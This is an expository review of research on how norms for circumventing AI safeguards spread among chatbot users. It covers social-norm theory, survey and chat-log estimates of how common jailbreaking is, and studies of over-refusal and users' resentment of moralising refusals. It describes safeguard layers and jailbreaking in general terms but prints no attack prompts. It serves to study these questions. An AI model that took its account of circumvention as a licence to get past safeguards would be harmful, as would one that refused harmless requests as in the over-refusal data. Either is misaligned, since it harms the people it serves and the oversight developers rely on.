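# How norms for circumventing AI safeguards spread through user communities

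## AI safeguards, jailbreaks and social norms

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer most of what people ask them. Their developers add safeguards, meaning anything that stops a system from giving harmful help. Some users deliberately get around these safeguards (circumvention), and some of them tell others how. In a forum where this happens every day, members may come to see circumvention as ordinary or even admirable, and to treat the safeguards with contempt.

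Social scientists explain changes of this kind through social norms, which are people's beliefs about what others in their group do and approve of. They have seldom studied the norms of people who circumvent AI safeguards, so much of the reasoning about these users is based on research into other behaviour, such as drinking, cheating in online games and, in the classic experiments, littering.

### The layers of protection

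Developers use several layers of safeguards. The International AI Safety Report (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence-in-depth and describes combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring so that one failure does less damage. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes the usual image for the strategy, a stack of Swiss cheese slices in which each slice has holes that the others cover.

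The first safeguard is training, in which the developer teaches the model to decline certain requests. A reply that declines all or part of a request is called a refusal. What a model refuses can change without notice. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that asks models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, depending on the model. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 began refusing far more material about Israel, although OpenAI had announced no change. Encyclopedia text is generally harmless, so many of the refusals in the study were presumably over-refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests.

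OpenAI has tried to make this layer less blunt. The *GPT-5* system card (the safety document released with the model) describes a shift in training from a yes-or-no judgement of the user's intent to a focus on whether the reply is safe. This is meant to let the model answer a biology question in general terms and leave out detail that would help someone do harm. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic.

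A second layer consists of classifiers, which are separate from the model that talks to the user. They check requests or replies and block those they classify as harmful. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several at once, each looking for one kind of violation during the conversation. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce malware, for example, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in a few cases, stop the reply altogether. The classifiers have to process trillions of tokens (the fragments of words that models work with) at an acceptable cost and without interfering with harmless use, which makes it harder to catch every violation.

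Usage rules bind the user, not the model. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists what the company may prohibit, from weapons development to "attempts to circumvent our safeguards". Under such a rule, a person who tricks the chatbot breaks the terms even if the resulting text is harmless. Automated tools flag suspicious activity, and OpenAI can warn users or revoke their access. According to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, received 36,000 appeals and reversed 1,500 bans. These figures cover all violations, not only circumvention.

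Safeguards differ between models. According to the system card for *GPT-5.6*, a 2026 release, OpenAI matched the safeguards for each model in the family to what that model could do. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, are harder to safeguard. When someone runs one at home, there is no account for a company to close and no company filter. Circumvention therefore includes switching to a model without safeguards, which requires no trickery.

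### What a jailbreak is

A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to produce what its safeguards exist to prevent. The word comes from mobile phones, where early iPhone owners jailbroke their devices to change the background image or install pirated software (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023). People needed specialised knowledge to jailbreak a phone, but they can jailbreak a chatbot using ordinary language. *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, the 2023 paper by Inie and colleagues, cites an experiment with 92 participants in which people without technical training managed to jailbreak language models. When a behaviour takes so little skill, people's desire to do it and their views on whether it is acceptable probably matter more.

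Researchers define jailbreaking differently. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) count any attempt to overcome a system's built-in limits, successful or not. Volunteers who tested their questionnaire found the questions on jailbreaking unclear, so the final version asked in steps whether a chatbot had ever refused a task, whether the person had then tried to get the output anyway, and why. By this measure, someone who persisted after a single unreasonable refusal counts as a jailbreaker. This definition is reasonable for a survey of the general public, but the results describe a much wider population than the people who trade jailbreaks in forums.

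### Who gets around safeguards

Most people who try to get around AI safeguards are probably casual users. In Grosse and Ebert's survey of regular chatbot users in Britain, more than a quarter had tried to get something the system had refused. They cited entertainment, curiosity about the limits, and wanting a particular piece of information about equally often. One respondent was writing a book and needed a gory scene. Another felt the chatbot had misread the request and said, "I was doing nothing wrong". The researchers doubt that many of these people would call themselves jailbreakers, and suggest that "exploring a new technology" would often be a better description.

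Hobbyists and red teamers enjoy the contest itself. Red teaming means attacking a system to find and report its weaknesses. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who did this in the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, including research scientists, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Their study describes the activity as limit-seeking and non-malicious, driven mainly by curiosity and fun, with some concern about the harm that language models might do. People shared their results with one another, and a few prolific posters' accounts became public references that the developers also consulted.

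The term "non-malicious" needs some care because the researchers recruited the most active participants in open discussion and then asked them for more names. A sample recruited this way is unlikely to include people with something to hide.

The remaining users want the harmful output itself, for fraud, malware or more serious harm. Researchers learn little about them from interviews and surveys, and much of what outsiders know comes from developers' own investigations. Anthropic monitors social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums for such users.

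The groups have different motives but can read the same posts. A jailbreak that a hobbyist publishes for fun works equally well for a novelist writing a gory scene and for a fraudster. People also move between groups, and a user who starts out irritated may continue because they enjoy the challenge.

### Two accounts of a social norm

Psychologists usually distinguish between descriptive and injunctive norms, following *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990). A descriptive norm concerns what most people do, and it influences behaviour because the popular choice seems sensible. An injunctive norm concerns what most people approve or disapprove of, and it influences behaviour through the prospect of social reward or punishment. The two often coincide, which makes them easy to confuse, but they can also conflict. Cialdini and colleagues argued that people then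 follow whichever norm they are paying attention to.

One experiment tested the idea with litter. Researchers either cleaned the floor of a hospital car park or covered it with rubbish, put a handbill under each windscreen wiper, and watched what 139 returning drivers did with it. In the dirty car park 41% dropped the handbill, against 11% in the clean one. When an accomplice first dropped a handbill in plain view, the gap widened to 54% against 6%. Imitation alone would have raised littering in both conditions. Seeing the accomplice litter seems to have made drivers notice the state of the floor and take their cue from it.

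A later experiment put the two norms in conflict. The floor was always littered, but the researchers sometimes swept the litter into three piles, a sign that somebody disapproved. Among drivers who saw the accomplice drop a handbill, 45% littered when the litter was scattered and 18% when it was in piles. Without the accomplice, sweeping made almost no difference (33% against 29%).

The finding that the state of people's surroundings affects their behaviour looks more reliable than the finding that a single piece of litter can reduce littering. The second finding came from a dormitory, where one conspicuous piece of litter on a clean floor reduced littering, supposedly by drawing attention to how clean the rest was. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching chapter, reports a 2021 replication in which the surroundings again affected behaviour, but even one piece of litter could lead people to break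 the rule.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri asks for more before she will call something a social norm. Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), treats a norm as something that exists only because enough people believe it exists and expect one another to follow it. The book's first chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, gives the conditions. A rule is a social norm in a population if a large enough part of that population meets both of these:

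- Contingency: the person knows that the rule exists and applies to this type of situation.
- Conditional preference: the person prefers to follow the rule, provided that they believe enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). For some people the second belief must include the possibility of reward or punishment.

In Bicchieri's definition, people's willingness to follow a norm is conditional. People brush their teeth whether or not their neighbours do, so brushing is a shared habit and not a norm. When people copy others without believing that anyone expects them to, as with a fashion, Bicchieri calls this a descriptive norm. Her definition also allows a norm to exist while nobody follows it, because the people who would follow it under the right conditions do not believe that those conditions hold.

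A social norm in this sense differs from both a formal rule and a moral conviction. Bicchieri gives the example of a country where bribery is illegal and many citizens privately condemn it, yet it is widespread and tolerated. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, adds a test based on everyday excuses. Someone can passably excuse not paying their dues by saying that nobody else pays, but a soldier cannot excuse killing prisoners by saying that the other soldiers did it.

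### A user deciding whether to post

Suppose a user has found a working jailbreak and is wondering whether to post it in a forum. Neither Cialdini nor Bicchieri studied such a case, so what follows applies their theories by analogy.

On Cialdini's account, a user browsing a jailbreak forum is in a similar position to someone in a littered car park. A front page full of other people's jailbreaks is evidence of what members do, while upvotes, grateful replies and moderators' removal notices are evidence of what they approve or disapprove of. A user who focuses on the crowded front page will tend to post. A prominent warning above the same page resembles litter swept into piles, since it shows that the behaviour is common and that somebody objects to it. The theory predicts that the warning will reduce posting, but only if users notice it.

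Bicchieri's account starts from the fact that posting a jailbreak is risky. The developer may read the forum and close the gap, and the user may lose an account. A member who only reads gets everyone else's discoveries at much less risk. If all members reasoned this way, nobody would post anything. Bicchieri argues that a norm changes what people gain and lose in such a situation. Contributors earn praise and reputation, and those who only take may meet ridicule or exclusion. A forum can then settle into either of two stable outcomes, everybody sharing or nobody sharing, depending on what its members expect of one another.

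In Bicchieri's account, a user who posts a jailbreak is following a social norm only if they do so because they believe that other members usually share what they find and that those members think people ought to share. Someone who would post without those beliefs, out of pride or for fun, is not following a norm, even though the post looks the same. Norms also depend on the situation. A forum may applaud a jailbreak that produces violent fiction but expel a member who wants help with a weapon, and a user who posts freely there may say nothing about it at work.

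### What a patch can reach

The technique is one of two things that can spread from that post. It is an input that works on certain models for a limited time. A developer who learns of it can retrain the model, adjust a classifier or close accounts, and the technique may then stop working.

A community's belief that using jailbreaks is normal and right consists of what users expect of each other, so patching a jailbreak does not directly change it. Members who thought that everyone there gets around the filters, and that only a fool accepts a refusal, still think so when the old jailbreak fails, and they look for another. Failures could weaken the belief indirectly if they became so common that members stopped seeing others succeed and revised their idea of what everyone does, but that would take more than one patch.

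Jailbreak techniques and norms can also spread separately. One person can copy a jailbreak from a search result without caring what any forum's members think, while another can pick up from jokes and screenshots the idea that refusals deserve contempt without ever learning a method. This complicates measurement. A count of jailbreak posts tracks techniques and gives some indication of what people do, but it cannot show whether members feel that others expect them to jailbreak, so researchers have to ask them.

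Most of the questions that follow are about the norm. They include how common circumvention is, how common users think it is, and why a refusal leaves some people feeling entitled to get around it. Norm entrepreneurs, the people and companies that work to change what a group approves of, help shape the norm, as do the votes and copying that turn scattered approval into a group's settled view. When a platform bans a community, techniques and norms may move together, or only one of them may survive the move. How long a safeguard lasts depends on technique and also on how many people keep searching for ways around it and share what they find. Developers' public statements about their safeguards matter mainly for the norm, because they cannot fix a flaw in a model but may change what users think of people who exploit one.

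## How common circumvention is and how common it looks

In Grosse and Ebert's British survey, about a quarter of regular chatbot users had tried to get past a refusal. This is probably the best available estimate of how common circumvention is among the general public. Researchers know much less about people's beliefs about how common it is, although norms depend on those beliefs.

### What users report

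In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 adults through Prolific, an online panel, chosen to match the UK population in age, gender and ethnicity. Just over a third (1,166) used a chatbot at least once a week, and 1,043 of these completed the main questionnaire. The researchers dropped 137 people who had failed a quality check, rushed, or said they did not use chatbots after all, which left 906.

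Of these participants, 351 said that a chatbot had "intentionally refused an answer or a task". When asked whether they had tried to get the output anyway, 114 of them answered "Yes, once" and 117 answered "Yes, frequently". There was no option in between, so someone who had tried twice had to pick the closer one.

The 231 people who had tried to get past a refusal make up 25% of the whole sample, or 28% of the 834 who seem to have answered the question about refusals. They also make up about two thirds of those who remembered a refusal, so trying again was the usual response. Most of the people who had never tried could not recall a refusal. How common circumvention is therefore depends partly on how often the systems refuse, and a developer could lower the figure by reducing over-refusals, without changing anyone's attitude.

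This measure is broad, but it misses anyone who used a jailbreak from the start and so never saw a refusal, and anyone who switched to a model without safeguards. The researchers did not ask whether the attempts worked. They also relied on participants' memory and honesty, and some may not have admitted their attempts even in an anonymous survey.

Many people had mixed motives. The questionnaire offered three, and each applied to just over half of the 231 people. Of these people, 65 chose two motives and 38 chose all three.

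In 2024, men were about twice as likely as women to have tried circumventing AI safeguards (168 of 520 men, or 32%, against 60 of 380 women, or 16%), though the figures do not explain why. Age made no significant difference. People who rated themselves as more skilled with chatbots had tried more often. Very new and very long-standing users were both more likely to have tried than those in between. When Grosse and Ebert combined these traits in one regression model, none of them predicted who had tried. This is surprising given the wide gap between men and women, and the researchers suggest that overlap between some of the traits may have affected the analysis.

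About 36% of the adults screened were weekly users, so a quarter of weekly users is roughly 9% of all British adults, leaving aside people who use chatbots less often. That share may have changed since. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI* (2026), a survey of 5,119 people, found that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from roughly a third in 2024, as reported by The Next Web (2026). People who started using chatbots later may be less inclined to experiment than early users, and newer models may refuse less, so the British figure could now be too high. It could also be too low, because people have had two more years to encounter a refusal.

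### What the chat logs add

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) draws on records of what people typed rather than what they remembered, using 2,224,629 conversations from six public collections. Two of the collections each contain about a million conversations from the general public. Some of the smaller ones come from people more likely to test a chatbot's limits, including participants at two DEF CON hacker conferences and users of ShareGPT, a site that invited people to post their "wildest ChatGPT conversations".

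The researchers counted 36,288 "successful" jailbreaks (1.6% of conversations) and 73,941 "unsuccessful" ones (3.3%), but these labels are misleading. Automated tools scored messages for toxic language on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers classed a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the chatbot scored above 0.5, and as an unsuccessful one if only the user did. They deliberately ignored intent because it is hard to judge from a log.

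Swearing at a chatbot over a broken spreadsheet and getting a polite reply counts as a failed jailbreak attempt under this method, while a user who politely asks for help with fraud and gets it is counted as having a normal conversation. Because the errors run in both directions, the totals are neither an upper nor a lower bound on the number of real jailbreaks.

The share of conversations that contain a circumvention attempt can also differ from the share of people who have made one. Suppose 1,000 people each have 100 conversations with a chatbot, and 250 of them try to get past a refusal in two of those conversations. A quarter of the people have then attempted circumvention, but only 0.5% of the conversations contain an attempt. A few very persistent users could produce the opposite pattern, with attempts in a large share of conversations but by a small share of people. The 5% in the logs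 and the 25% in the survey are therefore compatible, and neither figure can be calculated from the other.

Creo and colleagues mainly asked whether jailbreaks are more elaborate than ordinary conversation. They took a sample of 103,981 conversations, balanced as far as possible across collections and types, and applied twelve measures of complexity, including length, vocabulary variety, readability and how far a compression algorithm could shrink the text. They compared groups using Cliff's delta, the probability that a random conversation from the first group scores higher than a random one from the second, minus the probability of the reverse. A delta of 0 means neither group tends to score higher.

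The average delta was 0.016. Only three of 36 comparisons exceeded the threshold for a small difference, all of them between "successful" jailbreaks and normal conversations. The largest was for length, at 0.20, which means the jailbreak was longer in about 60% of random pairs. The other two reflected slightly more repetitive wording. Conversations from the jailbreaking communities differed little from those on general platforms, and the largest gaps were between the two DEF CON events.

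The researchers conclude that ordinary users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity, and add that none of the measures followed a power law, a distribution in which a few extreme cases are far larger than the typical one. The claim that users are stuck goes further than the evidence. Measures of vocabulary and length cannot detect a clever idea in a short, plain message. The "jailbreak" groups also contain an unknown number of people who were only being rude, which would make these groups look more like everyone else. It still seems plausible that most attempts resemble ordinary conversation, since people without technical training can jailbreak a chatbot.

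Creo and colleagues had only one dataset suitable for studying changes over time, WildChat. Its users' messages did not become noticeably more toxic or more complex. The chatbots' replies became less toxic in June 2023 (a delta of −0.22) and mostly stayed that way, which Creo and colleagues attribute to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They see this as evidence against an escalating arms race, but warn that the balance could change if ordinary users began copying sophisticated attacks published by researchers. The models involved are now several generations old. If a norm of circumvention had been spreading quickly among these users, one might expect toxic requests to have increased. They did not, though a measure of toxicity would not detect a rise in polite attempts.

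### Why a forum misleads its readers

Most users see other people's posts rather than surveys or logs, and people who have tried a jailbreak have more to post about.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 chatbot users, 200 have tried a jailbreak. Of those 200, 10% (20 people) post about it in a forum. Only 1% of the other 800 (8 people) post there, since few people write about a chatbot simply answering their question. A reader of the forum therefore sees 28 posters, of whom 20, or 71%, have tried a jailbreak, compared with 20% of all users in the group.

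The same calculation works for other numbers. If a share p of users have tried a jailbreak, a share a of those users post, and a share b of everyone else post, then the share of circumventers among posters is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The distortion depends only on the ratio of a to b. Here that ratio is ten to one, which turns true odds of 1 to 4 into apparent odds of 10 to 4. If everyone became twice as likely to post, the forum would be just as misleading. Rare behaviour is exaggerated the most relative to its true share. If only 50 of the 1,000 users had tried a jailbreak, circumventers would still make up about 34% of posters, nearly seven times their true share. Enthusiasts also tend to post more than once. If each of the 20 circumventers in the first example wrote five posts and the other 8 people wrote one each, 93% of the posts would come from circumventers, even before votes determined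 which posts readers saw first.

A careful reader could allow for all this, but Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) found in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* that people generally do not in a similar case. About 3% of active accounts on the discussion site Reddit had posted a severely toxic comment over 18 months, but those accounts produced 33% of the site's content. Across three studies with 1,090 Americans in total, participants guessed on average that about 41% of accounts had posted such a comment. In the first study, they guessed that the toxic accounts produced 38% of the content, which was close to the true figure. They seem to have attributed roughly the right amount of content to far too many people.

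In the second study, 185 participants sorted 20 sample comments into toxic and non-toxic with high accuracy, yet all but eight overestimated the number of toxic accounts. Misunderstanding the definition of toxicity therefore does not explain the result. But the size of the error depends on the cut-off for toxicity. With a looser cut-off of 0.5, a third of accounts had posted something toxic, and the average guess was only about eight points too high.

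There are several reasons for caution in applying this to jailbreaking. People tend to guess percentages too close to the middle of the scale, so they overestimate most small groups, whatever they have seen online. Lee and colleagues also found no link between time spent on Reddit and accuracy, whereas a simple version of the visibility argument predicts that heavy readers would be less accurate. Grosse and Ebert did not ask chatbot users to guess how many others circumvent safeguards, and nobody else seems to have done so. A true figure near a quarter also leaves less room for overestimation than one of 3%.

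### The stolen wood

If people do overestimate how common circumvention is, that belief may change what they do. The best-known evidence comes from Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona, where visitors were taking pieces of fossilised wood. Park signs warned that visitors stole 14 tons a year. Fewer than 5% of visitors took any wood, but the losses were large because the park had about a million visitors a year. As in the forum example, a true statement about volume gave a false impression of how many people were responsible.

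Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, tested four signs on 2,655 visitors over five weeks. At weekends they placed 20 marked pieces of wood along each of three paths, with a sign at the start of each, and counted the missing pieces two hours later. They then replaced the wood and rotated the signs. Two signs described what other visitors did (a descriptive norm), and two asked visitors to behave in a certain way (which the researchers treated as an injunctive norm).

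| Message on the sign | Pieces set out | Share taken |
|---|---|---|
| Many past visitors have removed wood | 240 | 7.92% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 300 | 5.00% |
| Please don't remove the wood | 300 | 1.67% |
| Please leave the wood | 300 | 5.33% |

Visitors who read that many others had taken wood stole more than visitors who saw one of the other three signs (7.92% against a combined 4.00%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Every path had a sign, so the experiment cannot show that this sign increased theft, though people often retell it as proof that it did. A Macmillan textbook caption, *Sign used in a field experiment in Petrified Forest National Park*, says visitors took more wood than when there was no sign, but that comparison is not in the 2006 paper.

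Only the first two signs told visitors what others did, so they are the ones to compare when asking how beliefs about a behaviour's prevalence affect people. The difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.17). The percentages also represent small numbers of stolen pieces: 19 in the first row of the table, 15 in the second, 5 in the third and 16 in the fourth. The statistical tests treated each piece as a separate event, although one family could have taken several.

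The clearest contrast was between the two requests, with "Please don't remove" the wood working better than "Please leave" it. The researchers attribute this to negative wording drawing more attention to the disapproval. Land and Water Partnership's *Effective Wording on Signs* summarises a related test that measured how many walkers strayed from a trail. Without a sign, 30.9% did, and a sign describing the bad behaviour of others was less effective than a direct request. Both tests give some support to the idea that advertising a problem is a poor way to discourage it, but neither is strong evidence that believing "everyone does it" makes people do it.

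### What students believe about drinking

The most thorough research on mistaken beliefs about other people's behaviour concerns student drinking. *Misperceiving the college drinking norm and related problems* draws on surveys of 76,145 students at 130 US colleges between 2000 and 2003. HealthDay's *College Students Overestimate Peers' Drinking* (2005) reported that more than 70% of the students overestimated how much their peers drank. At colleges where the typical student did not drink, only 21% of students knew this, and 60% thought that three or more drinks at a party was common.

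The usual theory is that students drink more to match a norm that is largely imagined. Heavy drinkers may also use their belief in that norm to excuse their own drinking. The parallel with jailbreaking is easy to see, but parts of the original finding are open to dispute.

Pape (2012), in *Young people's overestimation of peer substance use*, argues that researchers have exaggerated the misperception. They generally compare what students say about others with what students say about themselves, and people tend to understate their own drinking. Some of the heaviest drinkers may not answer surveys. Questions about "the typical student" are vague, and some respondents may picture a stereotype instead of an average. In one experiment Pape describes, adolescents were far more likely to say that their peers drank when the same questionnaire also asked about their own drinking. Separating the questions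 reduced the gap between belief and reality but did not remove it.

People also underestimate how common a behavior is. In a Norwegian survey of 11,158 senior high school students, 14% had used cannabis, but 67% put the figure for their age group at 10% or less. Among younger pupils, 38% said they did not know whether about half of Norwegians their age had tried the drug. Many people may have no opinion about how common a behavior is until a researcher asks. This is probably true of casual chatbot users when the behavior is jailbreaking, while regular readers of a jailbreak forum are more likely to have formed an impression.

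The direction of influence is also unclear. A Swiss trial, *Smartphone-Based Intervention Targeting Norms and Risk Perception Among University Students*, followed 1,770 students with unhealthy drinking habits, 78% of whom overestimated how much others of their age and sex drank. They averaged 8.59 drinks a week and guessed that their peers averaged 8.65. The students may have been drinking to keep up, or they may have assumed that other people were like them. Someone who jailbreaks chatbots every week could assume that others do too, without ever visiting a forum.

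Experiments that correct people's beliefs should help separate the two explanations. In the Swiss trial, average weekly drinking fell over six months from 8.93 to 7.11 drinks in the intervention group and from 8.25 to 7.68 in the control group. But the intervention also addressed the health risks of alcohol, so this comparison alone cannot show how much correcting beliefs contributed.

In the wider research, messages about what other people do or approve of have had little effect on behaviour. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) combined 89 randomised studies, with 85,759 participants, of messages meant to improve behaviour such as diet, drinking, vaccination and doctors' prescribing. On average, the messages moved behaviour by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect. Small studies with positive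 results were over-represented, a sign that researchers had left disappointing results unpublished. Correcting for this bias reduced the estimated effect to 0.01, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.09.

This result makes it hard to argue that telling people about a norm reliably changes what they do, but it is weaker evidence against the idea that beliefs about others matter. Only ten of the studies checked whether participants had misjudged the norm, according to the University of Innsbruck, so many of the messages may have had no misperception to correct. The messages also promoted healthy behaviour, whereas a jailbreak forum advertises rule-breaking. And many of the studies used a single letter or a few lines on a screen, which is a much weaker influence than a forum that someone reads every evening. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point to one study with an unusually large effect (0.99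 standard deviations), which tested a statewide media campaign lasting 15 months. One exceptional result among 89 does not show that repetition matters, but it would make sense if it did.

### Students using ChatGPT for graded work

The closest evidence involving AI is about expected approval. In *How to prompt ethical use?*, Tandoc, Seet and colleagues surveyed 540 university students in Singapore about using ChatGPT for graded writing assignments. They used the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that people's intentions depend on their attitude to an action, whether they expect others to approve, and how much control they feel they have. Students were more likely to intend to use ChatGPT if they thought others would approve, felt able to use it, and expected good results.

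Tandoc and colleagues do not list descriptive norms among the significant predictors in their abstract. Either students' beliefs about how many others used ChatGPT had no detectable effect, or the survey did not measure them. The second is quite possible, because the standard form of the theory treats norms as others' approval. In an earlier version of the project, *Just ChatGPT it*, Chng, Chin and colleagues (2024) surveyed 482 students and found that every factor except attitudes predicted intention. The later abstract lists fewer predictors, so the results may depend on the sample or on how the researchers built the model.

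The team interviewed 20 students and found that their sense of what was acceptable came partly from their classmates and partly from their own judgment. They considered how much an assignment counted towards the final grade and whether using ChatGPT would harm their learning.

These findings fit the idea that approval influences people more than how many others do something, as did the contrast between the two requests in the Petrified Forest. But a survey taken at one moment cannot show that approval causes intention, since students who already plan to use ChatGPT may persuade themselves that others would not mind. Students also may not do what they intend. A student who uses ChatGPT for an essay may be breaking a university's rule, but is not getting around any safeguard in the chatbot.

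### The missing experiment

No known experiment has changed people's beliefs about how common jailbreaking is and then observed whether they try it. The nearest seems to be *Would I regret being different?* (2025), which concerns norms about using AI at work. Participants imagined being new at a consulting firm and producing a market analysis with help from either a senior analyst or an AI tool. They also read what their superior or colleagues did, as a cue to which choice was normal. They then learned that clients had disliked the analysis, and rated how much they would regret having followed or departed from the norm. Using the tool broke no rule in this scenario, and the study measured only imagined regret.

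A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could show regular chatbot users one of two forum front pages, one with 20 jailbreak posts out of 28 and the other with 6, and ask what share of all users they think have tried a jailbreak. Each participant would then use a chatbot that refuses a harmless request, and the researchers would record who tried to get round the refusal. Asking for the estimate is essential because it would show whether the front page had changed participants' beliefs, which most of the trials of health messages did not establish.

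## How refusals produce resentment and justifications for getting around them

In Grosse and Ebert's survey, about two thirds of the people who remembered a refusal had tried to get the output anyway. Trying again in private is very different from sharing a group's contempt for safeguards. The shift probably starts when a chatbot declines a request and the user feels blocked or accused of something. The user posts the exchange in a forum, other people reply with similar stories, and somebody offers a reason why getting around the safeguard is fair. After enough of these threads, even members who have never had a request refused know how the group expects them to view refusals.

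Researchers have used experiments to study how refusals produce resentment. The evidence on how that resentment leads users to justify getting around refusals is thinner, and consists of an ethnography, accounts of two user revolts, and research on how people justify breaking other rules. No known study has followed a refusal from the user who received it to a forum post about it and measured what the post's readers came to believe.

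The refusals people post online are not a representative sample. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, searched news coverage and Reddit for refusals in mental health conversations and found mostly bad experiences, partly because people seldom write about exchanges that went well. Users also choose which refusals to post, and they are more likely to share an absurd one than one that makes them look bad. A forum's readers therefore probably see the chatbots' worst mistakes.

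### How much users dislike refusals

*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, read replies from two models and vote for the better one. Pasch separated ethical refusals, in which the model declines on ethical grounds, from technical ones, in which it lacks the information or ability to answer. Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons, technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. When the other model gave an ordinary reply, technical refusals won 13% of the time and ethical refusals 4%.

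Users seem to mind "I won't" more than "I can't", but the two kinds of refusal are given to different requests. If the request is for today's gold price, voters may prefer "I can't look that up" to an invented figure. They were also choosing the more useful of two replies, and someone can prefer an answer to a refusal without resenting the refusal.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people in the United States directly about their feelings. Each person used four chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. Participants made two requests to each chatbot, and the researchers supplied a harmless motive for one and a malicious motive for the other. For example, a participant asking how to light a fire without matches might play a camper or someone planning to destroy evidence. Some participants got full answers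 to their harmless requests and refusals of their malicious ones. The rest got the reverse.

The chatbots could refuse in four ways. A direct refusal gave no reason, an explained refusal gave one, a redirection offered related information instead, and partial compliance gave a vague, general answer without saying that anything was withheld. Participants rated each reply on several seven-point scales, producing 3,840 sets of ratings. The averages below are derived from the paper's regression results.

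| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethical appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| Explained refusal | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Direct refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 3.6 |

Zheng and colleagues found that the type of reply accounted for 21.9% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the reply, while the user's motive accounted for 0.04%. They conclude that developers should work on how models refuse more than on detecting intent.

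The figure for motive is misleadingly small because it is an average across different responses. If people approve more of refusing a malicious request and less of granting one, the two effects largely cancel out. Adding up the terms in the paper's more detailed regression suggests that this happened. Participants rated the appropriateness of a direct refusal at about 4.1 when their motive was malicious and 3.1 when it was harmless. They rated full answers at about 5.8 when their motive was malicious and 6.1 when it was harmless.

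Zheng and colleagues instead read that regression as evidence that people with malicious motives took refusals worse. But the study's design cannot separate the effects behind this reading, and the totals suggest the opposite. Participants were about 0.7 points less satisfied with a direct refusal when their motive was harmless than when it was malicious, and about equally satisfied with partial compliance under either motive. The type of reply still affected satisfaction more than the motive did, though partly because people like getting an answer.

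The requests were also mild. They included questions about balanced diets and classic jokes, and a chatbot would look silly refusing these whatever the user's motive. The participants were only playing malicious roles, so the study provides little evidence about people who actually want to cause harm.

Partial compliance did best of the four refusals, but it hides the fact that the system is refusing, and participants rated it right after a single exchange. Someone who relied on such a reply and later discovered what was missing might feel deceived. One person Tang and colleagues interviewed had come to prefer blunt refusals because they were easy to recognise, whereas gentler ones were "camouflaged".

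The evidence against very short refusals is stronger. *As an AI Language Model, I Cannot* compared styles of refusal in two earlier experiments, and participants found brief refusals without a reason more frustrating and less useful than the alternatives. Pasch found that the share of votes won by ethical refusals rose by about nine percentage points for each standard deviation increase in length.

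### The moral tone of refusals

A refusal can also suggest that the user has done something wrong. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and classified the replies. The models refused 77% of the time. Of the refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, such as harm or illegality, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the developer's rules and 1% cited a lack of ability.

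When a model gives an ethical reason for refusing, the problem appears to lie in the user's request, whereas a policy reason places it in the company's rules. Li and colleagues argue that models protect their own image as moral authorities at the expense of the user's. People usually soften a refusal with an apology or some hesitation, but none of the models hedged. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of refusals. By early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%.

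Even an apology may not help much. Zappavigna (2025), in *I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that*, examined the language of chatbot refusals and found that they opened with apologies but still moralised, advising users on what was "important" and "not appropriate".

Some expressions of concern also imply a judgement of the user. Li and colleagues found that some refusals of violent and sexual requests suggested the user seek professional help for their urges. They think this may provoke users into disputing the refusal, but they analysed only the models' text, not users' reactions. All their prompts were also harmful, so many of the users might have deserved some disapproval. A user who gets the same tone in reply to a harmless question has a better reason to resent it.

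Attributing a refusal to company policy would avoid blaming the user, but it might lead users to complain instead that a corporation is deciding what adults may read. In 39% of refusals, models also offered some safer alternative help.

### Refusals in conversations about mental health

People who confide in a chatbot may take a refusal more personally. Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Only 13 of the surveyed users had encountered a refusal, so the study describes reactions better than it estimates how common they are.

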